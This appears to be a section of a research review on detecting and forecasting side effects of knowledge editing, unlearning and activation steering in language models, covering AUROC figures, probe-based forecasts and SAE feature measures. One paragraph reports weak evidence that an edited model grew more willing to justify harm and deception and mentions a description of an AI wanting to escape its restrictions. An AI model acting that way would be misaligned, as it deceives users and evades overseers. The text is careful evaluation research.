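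Knowledge editing had the strangest side effects. One of the ten new "facts" was that Abel Seyler had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. After editing, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as exiles or political prisoners. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires. A standard benchmark barely detected these changes. It measures the probability that a model answers "yes" to each of its statements about personality and values, and that probability changed by only about 0.015 on average.

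Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model became more willing to justify harm and deception, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The description about entertainers and exiles had an AUROC of 0.88, while one about treating deception as a means to good ends had 0.58. Another, about an AI wanting to escape its restrictions, scored 0.58 on its own group of prompts and 0.49 on the others, which is no better than guessing. These descriptions can suggest what a targeted test of honesty should examine, but they don't establish that the model's honesty changed.

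After unlearning, the model more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect completions. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the pipeline had found a side effect unrelated to the intervention's subject. The effect was small, with a highest AUROC of 0.64. When Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as raters, one description survived with one rater and two with the other, compared with ten originally. These weaker raters may have missed a real effect, but a researcher who had used only one of them would have found almost nothing.

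Pope and colleagues treat the zero in the table as evidence that the pipeline does not report differences that don't exist. The zero is encouraging, but nobody knows whether unlearning left those answers unchanged, so the pipeline may have missed a real difference. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner test for false positives. In that test, at most about 5% of runs should produce any description that passes the correction.

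### What would carry over to steering

The planted changes in these experiments came from prompts and the others from changes to the weights, so none came from steering with SAE features. But the pipeline needs only two sets of texts, so with a few adjustments a researcher could use it to compare a steered model with an unsteered one.

The intended effect would be the easiest difference to find. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly every description would mention the bridge. One instruction in Pope and colleagues' pipeline could help by listing the themes already found and asking for different ones. In their tests, this made the descriptions slightly more varied, but fewer passed.

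For comparison, the researcher should also run the pipeline on a model steered with random features at the same strength. The answers should be longer than the 112 tokens that Pope and colleagues allowed, since a steered model's behaviour may change later in its answer. Proposing and testing each description cost them about nine cents, so 200 descriptions would cost about $18 for each feature and strength, plus the cost of generating the answers.

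The choice of prompts still limits what the comparison can find. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two similar methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. One method had language models describe the differences between answers, and the other used an SAE to find features that were more active on one model's answers. Both methods correctly identified that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption about gender. The model never stated that assumption in its answers to the 1,000 ordinary user prompts in the test.

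Rare changes can sometimes be detected. Both methods found harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the pairs of answers. But neither method can find a change that never appears in the answers. Kempf and colleagues point out that their evaluation covers only the differences that a method finds, so it can't measure how many it misses.

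### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Comparing texts finds side effects only after somebody has steered the model. Ong and colleagues tried to forecast them. They first measured real side effects so that they could check the forecasts. For each behaviour they could steer, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths and measured how the scores for all 67 behaviours changed as the strength increased. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

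The number of side effects varied widely with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect came from steering the model to explain policies more clearly, which raised its initiative score by 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 4.

To allow for side effects that aren't symmetric, Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

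$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$ estimates how steering with this vector changes the activations a few layers later, and $\mathbf{r}_j$ is a linear probe that detects behaviour $j$ in those later activations. A positive result predicts that steering towards $i$ will increase $j$. Ong and colleagues fitted $W$ and the probes on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

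The table shows the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured side effects of steering each behaviour. It covers only the affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, between 37 and 46 of the 67.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes applied to the real change in activations | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
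| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast clearly improves on similarity but still scores far below the maximum. On all 67 behaviours, its correlations were lower, between 0.22 and 0.30.

The third row helps explain the gap. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the model and recorded the resulting activations, the probes predicted the change in behaviour only about as well as before. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting behaviour from activations, not from estimating how steering affects activations across the layers. The probes were trained on ordinary text, and steering may produce activations unlike any in their training data.

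The direction of a side effect was easier to forecast than its size. For the 10% of side effects forecast to be largest, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Predictions based on the similarity between vectors were right in 66% to 75%, and the difference from the forecast was not statistically significant.

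The forecast also missed most of the largest side effects. Using it to flag a tenth of all possible side effects caught only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth, compared with 10% for random flagging. Flagging half caught 62% to 69%.

All these figures depend on an LLM judge. A second judge largely agreed with its scores. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the researchers' target of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

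### Measuring effects with SAE features

Ong and colleagues had to name their 67 behaviours in advance. An SAE offers a much longer list that nobody has to write, because each of its thousands of features can serve as a measurement. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used this idea to describe what a steering vector does. They generated text with and without steering, passed both sets of text back through the ordinary model, and compared the average activation of every feature:

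$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered text}}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered text}}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

They did this for all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 896 short texts for each. One feature was active on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years, and the features that rose included ones for the number two and for the last digit of a year. They could find this effect without guessing beforehand that a month feature would affect digits.

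But the feature that changed most has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. It rose more than three times as much as any other. A researcher can see that something common in the text has changed, but not whether it matters to a user.

A change in a feature doesn't by itself show a change in behaviour, even when the feature has a clear meaning. Chalnev and colleagues measured features in the finished text, so the words had changed, but we can't tell from an increase in digits whether the answers became less honest or less helpful. Kempf and colleagues had the same problem comparing two versions of a Gemini model. The language models' descriptions mentioned more tables in the newer version, while the SAE method detected more vertical bars and hyphens.

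When researchers record features *during* steering, the gap is even wider. A feature may rise without affecting the text, because later layers either don't use it or compensate for it. A behaviour can also change through many small shifts, or through the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture.

Chalnev and colleagues also steered with 50,000 different vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts $\mathbf{y}$ from the vector. They used the formula to design vectors that raise one chosen feature and change others as little as possible. On nine topics, these vectors scored an average of 0.36 for expressing the topic coherently, compared with 0.13 for ordinary SAE features and 0.22 for differences in means. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful for designing vectors, but it isn't a broad test of side effects, because the score covers only the topic and coherence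 of short texts.

### Predicting which features will be clean

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify well-behaved SAE features without steering any of the candidates. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistent and how widespread their effects were. If $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ is the change in the output scores in context $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ is its average over $n$ contexts, the two main measures are

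$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i, \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}\right)\right|, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{\text{number of later features changed}}{\text{average size of } \Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i}$$

A later feature counts as changed if its activation moves by more than 0.05. Duan then predicted both measures from properties of the feature, such as how many similar directions surround it, how often it is active together with other features, and how strongly its direction would affect the output scores if it reached them unchanged.

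These properties predicted side effects better than the feature's frequency or typical activation did. As a practical test, Duan ranked features the predictor had not been trained on, chose 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them in new contexts.

| Model | Consistency, predicted clean | Consistency, predicted messy | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
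| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The "clean" features were significantly better on both measures only on GPT-2 small, the oldest of these models. On Pythia they were more consistent, and on Llama and Gemma they affected fewer other features, though on Gemma the reduction was only about 4%. Crowding by similar directions was the most useful predictor on GPT-2 small, while the direct effect on the output scores was the most useful for predicting spread on Llama. A researcher can reuse Duan's method on a new model but would need to steer a few hundred of its features to refit the predictor.

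The consistency scores on Gemma and Llama are only about 0.2, so even a feature from the "clean" group changes the output scores in largely different ways from one context to another.

Duan's measures cover output scores and later features, not generated text, and they don't separate side effects from the intended effect. If a feature for weddings activates later features for brides and churches, those count towards its spread. The interventions were also weak. Duan added each direction once, at the last token, with a strength of 1. Chalnev and colleagues, working at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, tried strengths above 160 and applied them to every token. A feature that shows few side effects in Duan's tests may have more when steered that strongly.

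### Where a forecast can save work

Forecasts are most useful for choosing between candidate vectors. Ong and colleagues ranked steering vectors by the length of $W\mathbf{v}$, the estimated push at the later layer, and found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 with the vectors' total side effects. Differences in steering strength explained some of this. After adjusting for them, the correlations were 0.60 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.56 on Qwen2.5 7B, but only 0.27 on Gemma 3 4B, which was not quite statistically significant. Someone with 50 vectors for the same purpose could use this ranking to decide which to test first.

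A simple record of past side effects was a better guide to which behaviours to check than the forecast. The size of a side effect depended much more on the behaviour affected than on the one steered, and behaviours such as initiative and giving examples shifted easily whatever the vector. When Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours that had usually changed most under other vectors, 42% to 54% of their picks were among the new vector's largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's top five. A team that steers one model repeatedly could build such a record from its own tests. It would need a separate record for SAE features, because Ong and colleagues steered only with differences in means.

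A forecast is a poor reason to skip a test, especially a safety test. On four core safety behaviours, the forecast's average rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.18 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5 7B. Both figures are noisy because each correlation covers just four behaviours, but they are far too low to justify skipping a test of whether the steered model still refuses harmful requests.
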